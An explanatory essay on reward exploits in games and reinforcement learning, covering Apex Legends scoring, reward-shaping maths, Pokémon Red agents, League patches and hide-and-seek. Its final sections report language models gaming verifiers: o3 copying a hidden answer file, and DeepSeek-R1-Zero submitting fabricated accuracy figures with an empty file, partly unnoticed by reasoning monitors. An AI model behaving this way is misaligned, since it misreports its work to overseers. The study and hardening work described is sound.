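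EA got some of what it wanted. More players were still alive 15 minutes into a match, and the final fights involved more squads. But in EA's *July 2023 Ranked Dev AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with players, the developers agreed that they had "swung too hard" and described hiding and refusing to engage as exploitative play. EA didn't punish anyone for it and let players keep the Master rank they had earned, saying these players had "played by the game rules we implemented".

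The formula also gave out too many points. One squad finishes in each position in every match, so averaging the season 17 column gives the average squad's gain, about 33 points per match before bonuses. There are 24 divisions below Master, each 1,000 points wide, so a player with average results would reach Master after about 730 matches. Bonuses reduced that number, and EA said that bugs had added to the inflation.

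EA wanted at most 1 percent of players to be in Master or above. The developer's official figures, which counted only people who had played more than ten hours of ranked matches, had been 3.87 percent for the second half of season 12 and 0.45 percent for the second half of season 13. EA published the season 17 distribution as a graph, so the most precise numbers come from an unofficial tracking site. Esports Tales' *Apex Legends Rank Distribution in December 2025 Season 27* (2025) used the site's data to estimate the share of players in each rank. Its estimates for Master were 1.6 percent in May 2023, 11.7 percent in June and 25.6 percent in July. The site doesn't cover every player, but it had data on 3.9 million that season, and EA agreed that there were far too many Masters.

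The new formula fixed the inflation. Averaging the season 18 figures shows that most players gained about 5 points per match, while players in Diamond and above lost about 6. EA also cut two of the bonuses sharply. Esports Tales reported that 0.7 percent of players were in Master in October 2023, which was as far into season 18 as July had been into season 17. The change also held back weaker players. That October, 55 percent of players were in Rookie or Bronze, compared with 29 percent in July.

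It is less clear that the new formula discouraged hiding. EA had planned to raise the elimination bonus slightly but instead lowered the placement points, which made eliminations worth more by comparison. However, the heavier losses in Diamond and above, which EA had increased to slow the climb to Master, can favor caution. Suppose a cautious squad always finishes eighth, while a bold one finishes third half the time and fifteenth the other half. Before any bonuses, the season 17 formula gives the cautious squad 40 points a match and the bold squad an average of 57.5. Under the ordinary season 18 formula, they get 10 and 17.5. In Diamond and above, the cautious squad still gets 10, but the bold squad gets only 5.

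EA tried to stop players hiding mostly by changing the game itself. It removed several hiding spots from two maps, shortened the waits before the ring closed and cut the maximum match length by about two and a half minutes. It also raised the second ring's damage and lowered the fourth's.

The developers changed the scoring again for season 20 in 2024. Sports Illustrated's *Apex Legends Season 20* quotes the lead progression designer, Chris Cleroux, saying that the last several seasons had gone down a path that "isn't working the way we wanted". The developers brought back entry costs that rose with rank. According to GameLeap's *Apex Legends Season 20*, a kill was worth 10 points to a squad finishing eleventh or lower and 26 points to the winners, so hiding and reckless fighting both earned less than fighting and surviving. After reducing the focus on kills in season 17, the developers spent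 much of the next ten seasons adjusting how many kills a good placement should be worth, and they raised the value of eliminations again in season 27.

### An invented boat race

A designer who knows exactly how an agent weighs rewards can work out in advance how large a change has to be. An invented boat race can illustrate this, with the same fault as CoastRunners, where OpenAI's agent circled a lagoon instead of finishing. A boat in the lagoon can hit a cluster of targets worth 3 points every 10 steps, indefinitely. A boat that follows the course earns 1 point every 5 steps and crosses the finish line after 100 steps, which ends the race. Both boats first score at step 0.

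With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the returns are:

looping = 3 + 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + … = 3 / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 31.4

finishing = 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … + γ⁹⁵ = (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 12.9

An agent that maximises its return will therefore loop. The obvious amendment is a bonus for finishing. The boat receives the bonus after 100 steps, so discounting reduces it to γ¹⁰⁰, or 0.366, of its nominal amount. To make up the difference between 31.4 and 12.9, the bonus must exceed 18.4 / 0.366, or about 50.

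That number depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the agent gives much more weight to distant rewards, so looping is worth 301.4 and finishing is worth 19.1. The bonus must then exceed about 312. A bonus of 100 would get the agent with the lower discount factor to finish but leave this one circling, even though the game and the reward are the same. Researchers often choose the discount factor to make training work well, so somebody who adjusts it later could bring the exploit back without changing the reward.

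A designer could instead penalize the boat for every step it spends in the race. With γ back at 0.99, a penalty of c per step lowers the value of looping forever by 100c but the value of finishing by only 63.4c, because the penalties stop when the race ends. Finishing becomes better than looping once c exceeds about 0.50. At that point, finishing is worth about −19. If crashing also ends the race, the best policy is to crash at once, which loses only about half a point.

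The table compares several amendments at γ = 0.99, assuming that an immediate crash takes one step and earns no points.

| Amendment | Looping | Finishing | Crashing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Finishing bonus of 60 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Cost of 0.51 per step | −19.6 | −19.4 | −0.5 |
| Cost of 0.32 per step and finishing bonus of 30 | −0.6 | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| Each target pays only once | 3.0 | 12.9 | 0 |

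Combining a penalty with a bonus allows both to be smaller, but the designer has to check more alternatives. For example, with a penalty of 0.32 and a bonus of 25, finishing is worth 1.8, which is more than either looping or crashing immediately. But the boat could hit the lagoon targets once and then crash, which is worth about 2.7. The bonus of 30 in the table makes finishing worth more than that plan too.

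Rewarding each target only once removes the loop at any discount factor. The boat might still visit the lagoon before racing, since one lap there followed by the course is worth 3 + 0.904 × 12.9, or about 14.7, but further laps would earn nothing. EA made a similar change when it discarded repeated eliminations of the same opponent.

This amendment works only if the agent's state, the information it uses to choose actions, records which targets the boat has already hit. If the agent sees only the boat's position, it can't distinguish the first visit to the lagoon, worth 3 points, from the tenth, worth nothing. It would learn something like an average of the two values and might keep going back. Designers can solve this by making used targets disappear from the screen.

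### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

Rewarding an agent only for finishing a game can leave it with almost nothing to learn from, as in NetHack, so researchers add rewards for progress along the way, which they call reward shaping.

Shaping can create exploits of its own. Suppose the invented race gives 1 point for every step that takes the boat closer to the finish and nothing for a step away from it. Going straight to the finish earns a point on each of 100 steps, for a discounted total of 63.4 at γ = 0.99. But a boat can go forward for 90 steps and then alternate forever between five steps forward and five steps back, for a discounted total of about 80.3. A boat that maximizes its reward will therefore never finish the race.

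The mistake is to pay for moving forward without charging for moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whom Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, cite on this point, showed that designers can shape a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how far along the course the boat is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

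F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back.

The proof is easiest without discounting. If the boat goes from state A to B to C and back to A, the added rewards are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

A closed loop adds each potential once and subtracts it once, so the boat earns nothing extra, however many times it goes around.

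With discounting, the added rewards over a route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at each later state, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the boat circles forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) as long as the potentials are bounded. If the game ends and the designer has set the potential of every final state to zero, the total is also −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent started, so the order of the policies stays the same.

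A designer who keeps to this formula can't create a new exploit or remove an existing one, because shaping doesn't change which policies are best. In the invented race, looping was worth 31.4 and finishing 12.9. After shaping, they are worth 31.4 − Φ(s₀) and 12.9 − Φ(s₀), so looping still wins by the same margin, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The condition about final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential is the number of steps' worth of progress along the course, from 0 at the start to 100 at the finish, and the designer forgets to reset it to zero when the race ends. This accidentally adds a finishing bonus of 100, which is worth γ¹⁰⁰ × 100, or 36.6, after discounting. Finishing then earns a total of 49.5, more than looping, so the exploit disappears only because of the bonus.

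The theorem describes the best policy under a reward, which isn't always the policy an agent learns. Shaping changes what the agent tries early in training. A boat that gets an immediate reward for following the course might learn to race before it finds the lagoon, and training might stop at that point. The exploit would seem to be gone, but a longer or broader search could still find it.

### How experts edit rewards

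Researchers rarely derive a reward this carefully. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They would write a reward, train an agent, watch what it did and edit the reward. Booth and colleagues then ran two sets of experiments on what this process produces.

Both used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for the game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

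- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- fed but thirsty
- fed and not thirsty

Rewarding the score itself would mean using the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 1.

The first experiments tested whether a reward that works well for one agent also works well for another. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard method for small games, and ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and ranked the reward functions again. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

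In 1,000 further trials, Booth and colleagues tested a reward function with the values −1, −1, −1 and 0.1. They estimated its average total score during training at between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also tried 107 reward functions written by people with four learning algorithms. Most of the rankings were again nearly unrelated, although PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.25. For both, the best reward function was the score itself. The low correlations for the larger set may exaggerate the problem, since its reward functions were combinations of a few preset values and they had removed only some obviously bad ones. But experts wrote all 107, and each encoded the right behaviour in at least the easier layouts of the game.

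In the second set of experiments, 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning each had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

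Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions, and 97 percent departed from the plain score, although every algorithm on offer could have learned from it. Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by comparing the score of its best policy with that of the best policy for the real objective. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of a very simple game.

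The most common cause was the same as for the looping boat. Most participants (83 percent) at some point rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, without adding up what an agent would collect over time. One participant gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. This is a reasonable ranking of the situations, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever. Drinking earns 0.3 per step, while an agent that leaves to find food risks getting thirsty on the way and losing 1 point for every step back.

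About 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant's final reward function nevertheless gave 0.5 for that situation, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

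Booth and colleagues also tested whether the participants' edits had improved their rewards. They took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, and retrained agents on all of their attempts with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant had abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored about 1,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a participant's final reward may have been the best choice for the algorithm and settings they were using.

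That is also why trial and error can mislead a designer trying to remove an exploit. The designer edits the reward until the agent stops misbehaving, but usually tests it with only one algorithm and one discount factor. In the invented boat race, a bonus of 100 would pass that test with a discount factor of 0.99 but fail it with 0.999. The experts also had an advantage over most designers, because Booth and colleagues could check a reward against an exact score in Hungry Thirsty. They studied only this game, and they acknowledge that specifying the true objective is often hard in itself.

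### Reward edits in Pokémon Red

Larger games need more reward terms, and each term can become the target of an exploit. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy. The player explores a world of towns and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight other trainers. Pleines and colleagues compared several versions of the reward side by side, training each version five times. The full version had four parts:

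- 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle or completing a step in a quest.
- 0.005 points for each map position the agent had not yet visited in that episode.
- A healing reward of 2.5 points multiplied by the fraction of its maximum health that each Pokémon regained.
- 0.5 points for each level of the team's Pokémon up to a combined total of 22, and a quarter as much for each level after that, to discourage the agent from fighting weak wild Pokémon endlessly.

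The reward for new positions follows the rule of giving a reward only once per target, and the agent's input includes a map of the places it has visited, so it can tell where the reward is still available. An agent also can't earn this reward by watching animated water, which is how an earlier Pokémon agent earned a reward for seeing new things.

The healing reward had no such limit. Restoring one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5 points, more than completing an event, and the agent could do it again as soon as the Pokémon got hurt. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave called Mt. Moon. Both Pokémon have a move that drains health from the opponent, so they could drain each other almost indefinitely while the agent collected healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where the game restores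 a team's health, and got another reward. In some runs with other starting Pokémon, the agent stayed near its home town, fought wild Pokémon there and had the player's mother heal the team.

Pleines and colleagues also trained agents without the healing reward. The table gives averages per episode and the share of episodes in which the agent got through Mt. Moon to Cerulean City.

| Starting Pokémon | Healing reward | Heals | Pokémon Center visits | Reached Cerulean City |
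|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | yes | 12.8 | 19.1 | 85% |
| Squirtle | no | 1.5 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Charmander | yes | 25.9 | 57.8 | 53% |
| Charmander | no | 2.7 | 0.01 | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | yes | 399.3 | 88.2 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | no | 8.7 | 0.01 | 26% |

Removing the healing reward stopped the endless battles, and more agents reached Cerulean City, but the agents also almost entirely stopped going to Pokémon Centers. When a player's whole team faints, the game sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center they visited, or home if they haven't visited one. Agents without the healing reward therefore had to walk back from the start each time, and they progressed less in the later parts of the game. The share of episodes in which Squirtle agents beat Misty, the city's gym leader, fell from 27 percent to 7 percent, and their success rate on the next quest fell from 11 percent to zero. Results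 varied greatly between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The healing reward has the same fault as a reward for moving closer to the finish, because it rewards gaining health without penalizing its loss. The potential-based formula suggests a fix. If the potential is 2.5 times the team's combined health fractions, the agent loses about as much reward from damage as it gains from healing, so repeatedly losing and regaining health no longer yields a net gain. None of the versions that Pleines and colleagues compared penalizes lost health. By the same theorem, though, this fix would give the agent no lasting reason to heal beyond what the other rewards already provide. The agents without a healing reward hardly healed, so they might have needed an extra incentive that the formula can't provide.

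Changing the size of a reward also had unwanted effects. Without the reward for new positions, agents visited only 35 positions on average and achieved none of the milestones. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the reward by ten, one event was worth only 40 new positions instead of 400, and the agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. Only 4 percent of episodes got past the first gym leader, Brock. Because the agents were stuck in the early areas, they visited about 3,300 positions, compared with 4,300 for agents with the original reward.

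The reward for levels seems to have been unnecessary. Agents trained without it reached almost exactly the same top level as agents trained with it and completed slightly more milestones on average. Pleines and colleagues suggest that removing it let the agents concentrate on events, most of which are battles that raise levels anyway.

Discounting also influenced the agents' choices. When they could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock. Charmander was one or two button presses closer, so its reward arrived sooner. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away. Pleines and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997, which reduces a reward at that distance to about an eight-thousandth of its value.

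None of the agents reached the third gym, because a tree blocks the way. To get past it, the player must find a special move, teach it to a Pokémon and use it from a menu. Pleines and colleagues think this would require another reward, and warn that further refinements could bring new exploits and side effects. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found that agents in the same game often get stuck in loops of actions or repeatedly open menus. They set more modest goals, ending with the first battle against the player's rival, and combined detailed rewards with several layers of code that counteract loops and repeated button presses. This approach again requires detecting unwanted behaviour.

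## Balance patches and environment fixes

Designers can change the game itself so that it no longer permits an exploit. The new code applies to everyone from the day of its release, so designers don't have to catch players using the exploit or decide how many points it should earn. But players can still do anything else the code permits, and the designers have to work out what that includes.

### Repairing a game and rebalancing it

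In League of Legends, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's headquarters. Each player controls a champion, a character with its own abilities, and by February 2016 there were 128 champions. The publisher, Riot Games, bundles changes to the game into numbered updates.

Some of these changes are bug fixes, which restore what the programmers intended. *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs* (Kica, La Manna and colleagues, 2016) describes a fault that left a champion unable to cast spells after an interruption. Other changes are balance patches, which alter numbers or abilities that already work as intended. A buff makes a champion stronger, for example by raising its armour from 19 to 23, and a nerf makes it weaker.

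A tester can check a bug fix by interrupting the champion and trying the spell again. Riot has to judge an armour value by what happens when people play with it, because neither 19 nor 23 is the correct number.

Kica and colleagues classified all 7,710 changes in the 164 updates that Riot had released by February 2016. The median update contained 34 changes to gameplay, five to the game's appearance and only two bug fixes. Most of the gameplay changes altered a number, and buffs and nerfs were about equally common.

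### How Riot chooses what to change

Riot Games' */dev: Life of a Patch* describes how the company made update 9.13 in 2019. The designers began with larger changes that needed a lot of testing. They presented proposals to one another with a four-minute timer, then voted on whether to keep talking. The whole team playtested the changes twice a day, and a separate group of highly skilled analysts ran its own playtests. Some champions have problems that changing their numbers can't fix, and redesigning their abilities usually takes more than a few weeks.

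The team left simple buffs and nerfs until the end of the cycle so that it could use about five days of data from the previous update. It looked at how often each champion won and how often players banned it. (Before a ranked match, each team bans a few champions from that match.) For the best players, the team also used "presence", the share of matches in which somebody picks or bans the champion.

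| Players | Nerf | Buff |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Win rate above 54.5%, or above 52.5% if the veto rate is over five times the average | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | Win rate above 54%, or above 52% if the veto rate is over five times the average | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | Veto rate above 45% | Presence below 5% |
| Professional | Presence above 90%, or above 80% on average over two updates | Presence below 5% |

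(For veto rates between the average and five times the average, the win-rate limit falls gradually.)

A champion qualified for a nerf if it crossed the limit in any one group, but for a buff only if it was below the limit in all of them. Riot wrote that these thresholds took all the guesswork out of the choice. In the same update, though, it nerfed Sona, who had not crossed any of them, because the team thought she encouraged an unhealthy style of play. Riot had less data on items, so it changed those mostly from experience.

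The designers then had to decide which number to change. Sejuani had crossed the limit only among professionals, who were buying a particular health item early. Riot reduced the health she gains per level, expecting this to slow the professionals down without hurting ordinary players much. Syndra was weak outside professional play, and Riot wanted to raise her win rate by only half a percentage point to one point. It increased the mana (the resource used to cast spells) she gains per level, because that statistic usually has a small effect. To move a win rate by more than two points, Riot would change a champion's strength early in the match.

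### A weakened rock that players choose more often

These targets depend on a nerf making a strategy less successful and a buff making it more successful. That holds if opponents keep playing as before, but they also respond to the patch. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, their response can make a weakened strategy more popular.

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes one point from the loser. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing how often they make each choice, both choose rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each.

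A designer now nerfs rock so that it takes only half a point when it beats scissors. In a video game, this would be like reducing rock's chance of beating scissors from 100 percent to 75 percent, since winning three rounds out of four and losing the other gives an average gain of half a point. If an opponent chooses rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, the average gains are:

rock = ½s − p

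paper = r − s

scissors = p − ½r

Players in equilibrium must gain equally from every choice they use, because otherwise they would switch to the better one. The two players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss, so that equal gain must be zero. The second line then gives r = s, and the first gives p = ½s. The three frequencies add up to 1, so

s + ½s + s = 1

and s = 0.4. Players therefore choose rock 40 percent of the time, paper 20 percent and scissors 40 percent. The nerf has made rock more popular, and paper, which the designer didn't touch, has lost almost half its share.

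This happens because scissors now loses fewer points to rock. Players choose scissors more often, which makes paper, the only choice that beats rock, riskier. In general, if rock takes *a* points from scissors, paper takes *b* from rock and scissors takes *c* from paper, the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors are in the ratio *c* : *a* : *b*, where each choice's term is the number of points at stake in the matchup it isn't part of.

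| Change | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rock takes 0.5 from scissors | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Rock takes 0.1 from scissors | 47.6% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| Scissors takes 0.1 from rock | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Paper takes 2 from rock | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Scissors takes 0.5 from paper | 20% | 40% | 40% |

If a designer keeps reducing rock's advantage over scissors, rock becomes more common until scissors starts to beat it. Scissors then beats everything, and rock disappears. To make rock less common without eliminating it, the designer could increase what rock loses to paper or reduce what scissors gains from paper.

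The result depends on the loser losing exactly what the winner gains. If rock gains only half a point from scissors but scissors still loses a full point, the equilibrium is 33.3 percent rock, 26.7 percent paper and 40 percent scissors, so the nerf doesn't change rock's popularity. Win rates in a two-team game meet this condition, because one side's win is always the other's loss.

It also assumes that players know or learn the new values, care only about winning, and can switch at no cost. League players have favourite champions and need practice to play a new one well. Players who copy whatever won last week might also keep circling the equilibrium without settling there.

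Win rates also depend on when they are measured. Just after the nerf, when players still choose each option a third of the time, rock wins 41.7 percent of its games and scissors wins 58.3 percent (counting a tie as half a win). Once players reach the new equilibrium, both win rates return to 50 percent. By Riot's thresholds for average players, rock would qualify for a buff in the first week but not later. A designer who looked only at win rates after play had settled would not detect the nerf's effect, even though paper's share of choices had fallen from 33.3 to 20 percent.

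### What patches did to League of Legends

Kica and colleagues compared Riot's changes with the results of 465,000 ranked matches in North America, played by about 11,000 people between 2014 and early 2016. They calculated every champion's win rate for each update. The win rates averaged close to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and very high and very low rates were rarer than in a normal distribution. They concluded that patches tend to keep champions near 50 percent.

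The average win rate is weak evidence that Riot's patches keep champions balanced, since half of the champions in every match are on the winning side. The shortage of extreme win rates is better evidence, because we would expect it if Riot kept correcting outliers. However, there is no unpatched version of League of Legends for comparison, and players also correct imbalances themselves by picking counters to strong champions, as in rock-paper-scissors.

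Kica and colleagues also found that champions whose win rates were further from 50 percent had received more changes. Riot may focus most on champions that are too strong or too weak. The changes could also have pushed some of those champions away from 50 percent, since the win rates are from after each update.

Individual champions' win rates sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the one Riot intended. Urgot, an obscure champion, received eight buffs in one update, and his win rate fell by 29.5 percent. His pick rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent of matches, so Kica and colleagues think the buffs attracted players who had little practice with a difficult champion. Some of the fall may also be due to chance. The data covers at least 39 updates, with an average of at most about 12,000 matches per update. At a pick rate of 0.5 percent, Urgot would appear in only about 60 of those matches.

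Kalista's win rate rose by 4.9 percent after three unambiguous nerfs. The most likely explanation is that Riot, in the same update, strengthened several champions who are good at killing characters of her type. Kalista escapes those champions better than her rivals do, so she may have gained relative to her rivals. Riot also redesigned Gangplank's abilities, with many small nerfs and other changes that nobody could classify in advance as good or bad. His new abilities worked well together, and he won more often.

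So even an accurate count of buffs and nerfs is a poor guide to what a patch will do. *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017), a paper on uses of AI in this type of game, observes that designers often buff or nerf a character in successive updates until they get the effect they want. Booth and colleagues found similar trial and error among experts who write reward functions, although a game company learns the result of each attempt from live matches.

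### What OpenAI changed in hide-and-seek

An environment fix is the equivalent of a patch for a learning agent. Researchers change the simulator to make an exploit impossible and leave the reward unchanged. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, researchers fixed some exploits, penalized some and left others alone.

The agents, which trained by playing against each other, went through six stages of strategy. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place, and after another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

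But after 380 million episodes, the seekers found a way to use the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and an agent that grabbed the box beneath it took the box along. The researchers called this box surfing, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was unexpected but exciting (*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*). By about 458 million episodes, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes as well.

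Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game and reported it as the fifth stage because they wanted to know how far competition would push agents to use tools, and surfing was a new use. In a commercial game, it would probably count as a bug, since a person standing on a crate can't propel it across a room. Stopping agents from moving while off the ground would have eliminated both the fifth and sixth stages.

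The hiders' defence only partly countered surfing. Their average reward kept falling even after they had discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock every box. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a single hider.

The researchers did intervene when agents left the game altogether. They added the outer walls and the penalty described earlier because hiders in the early version took a box and ran away with it forever. According to Packt Hub, this happened only rarely even without a penalty. The hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles, as Benson reported in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*. In a simpler version with a single fixed room, Baker and colleagues penalized agents for leaving the environment or taking an object out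 of it.

OpenAI described another exploit, in which seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2019). Baker and colleagues said their agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and they left building environments without such faults to future research.

One of their variants shows that a penalty can leave the opportunity for an exploit in place. In this game, seekers tried to collect food that hiders tried to protect. During the preparation period, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

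Baker and colleagues tried this game with three versions of a penalty for hiders who went too close to the outer wall. They introduced the penalty to keep hiders near the food, not to stop them from trapping seekers, but it also penalized hiders for visiting the corners.

| Penalty near the wall | Training before the trap emerged | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
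| After the preparation period | 70 billion samples | All the hiders left the trap |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion samples | They stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training the hiders needed, but they still learned to trap the seekers. An environment fix that made frozen seekers impossible to push would presumably have stopped this method, however strong the penalty was.

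Environment fixes can also remove behaviour that the researchers want to keep. With one agent on each team, the main game produced all six stages when walls were placed randomly, but only two when there were no walls, even though the reward was the same. In the version without walls, the hiders ran about carrying boxes as shields. Removing the walls to stop an exploit that involved them would therefore also have removed four of the six stages.

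Newer agents may discover what an environment allows much sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained agent that can reason about what happened in a game and revise its approach. It reports strategies resembling the main milestones of the 2019 experiment, without the long period of random exploration. Its agents took turns and saw the world through generated images, so the games aren't directly comparable. Still, a designer might have much less time to notice a fault before such an agent exploits it.

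### Hardening a test for language models

Language models that write and run code also work in an environment, made up of files, tools and a program that checks the result, called a verifier. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how much a better environment reduces exploits. Its tasks include searching logs, processing data and speeding up a program. Every task has an honest solution, but there are also shortcuts.

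In one task, a model had to search a large log for entries that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, found the verifier's file of answers, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program checked only for the right kinds of numbers and a model file, and submitted made-up but plausible numbers with an empty file.

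Thaman ran 13 models in an ordinary environment and in a hardened one. The ordinary version kept the checking scripts and other task-related files where the models could read them, as many public tests do. The hardened version had four changes:

- Strict rules for the format of the output, with write protection for files that affected the score.
- Less access to files that the task didn't require.
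- Checks that the model had really completed each step.
- Random variation in intermediate results, so a model couldn't easily guess them.

The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed 83.2 percent of tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8 percent in the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strict output rules and write protection alone reduced exploits by 41.5 percent, and limiting file access alone reduced them by 36.9 percent. All four measures together reduced them by 87.7 percent, so each seems to have blocked some exploits that the others missed.

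The steady success rate suggests that hardening caused little over-restriction. For example, o3 solved the log task without cheating once the answer file was removed. But exploits occurred in so few runs that the success rate could have dropped by only a few points even if all of those runs had failed. The baseline is also a little unclear. The exploit rates Thaman gives for individual models average about 4.6 percent, so the comparison presumably includes some longer or harder tasks.

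A change to the environment, such as removing an answer file so that a model can't copy it, doesn't depend on anyone recognising bad intentions. Among models that displayed their reasoning, 72 percent of runs with an exploit included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have missed the other 28 percent.

Models also use exploits more often when a task is harder to solve legitimately. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any new shortcuts, raising the median number of steps in a legitimate solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0 to 1.8 percent) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (from 13.9 to 22.3 percent). For models that started at zero, the individual increases were too small to be statistically significant. A designer who makes a task harder may therefore need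 to harden its environment again, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

Hidden checks had a similar drawback. Exploit rates rose sharply in chains of five tasks, the shortest length at which a model had to produce something it couldn't test. Thaman thinks models are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't tell whether their honest work is correct. Hiding the test may therefore make models more likely to look for shortcuts, even though it stops them from copying the answer.

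The benchmark measured finished models, which were not learning from their scores. The hide-and-seek agents had hundreds of millions of episodes to find a fault and get better at exploiting it. A model trained in the hardened environment might eventually do the same, so 0.8 percent is not an estimate of how many exploits would remain after training. Thaman expects later models to find subtler exploits, which would require further hardening.

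### Testing rules with agents and keeping agents up to date

Learning agents can also help amend games that people play. A game company usually learns what a patch does by releasing it, but an agent can play a new version thousands of times before anybody else does. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to explore alternative rules for chess. The program learns board games by playing against itself, so it doesn't need records of human games, which don't exist for a new variant. One variant removed castling, the move that tucks the king away behind a rook. Chess.com helped announce no-castling chess and presented annotated games so people could judge whether they liked it.

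An agent of this kind can show whether a rule gives one side an advantage when both sides play very well, but it's less informative about ordinary players. Riot has separate thresholds for different levels of skill because a champion can be too strong for professionals and too weak for everyone else. Urgot's buffs seem to have failed because the people who tried him weren't used to him, which wouldn't have been a problem for an AlphaZero trained on the new version.

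Retraining an agent for every proposed change would also take a lot of computation in a game as large as Dota 2, a team game similar to League. *Off The Beaten Lane* instead suggests a simple model of combat that estimates how a small change affects individual items and abilities. This might catch an item that has accidentally become twice as powerful, but it probably wouldn't predict something like Kalista's rise, which depended on what other players chose.

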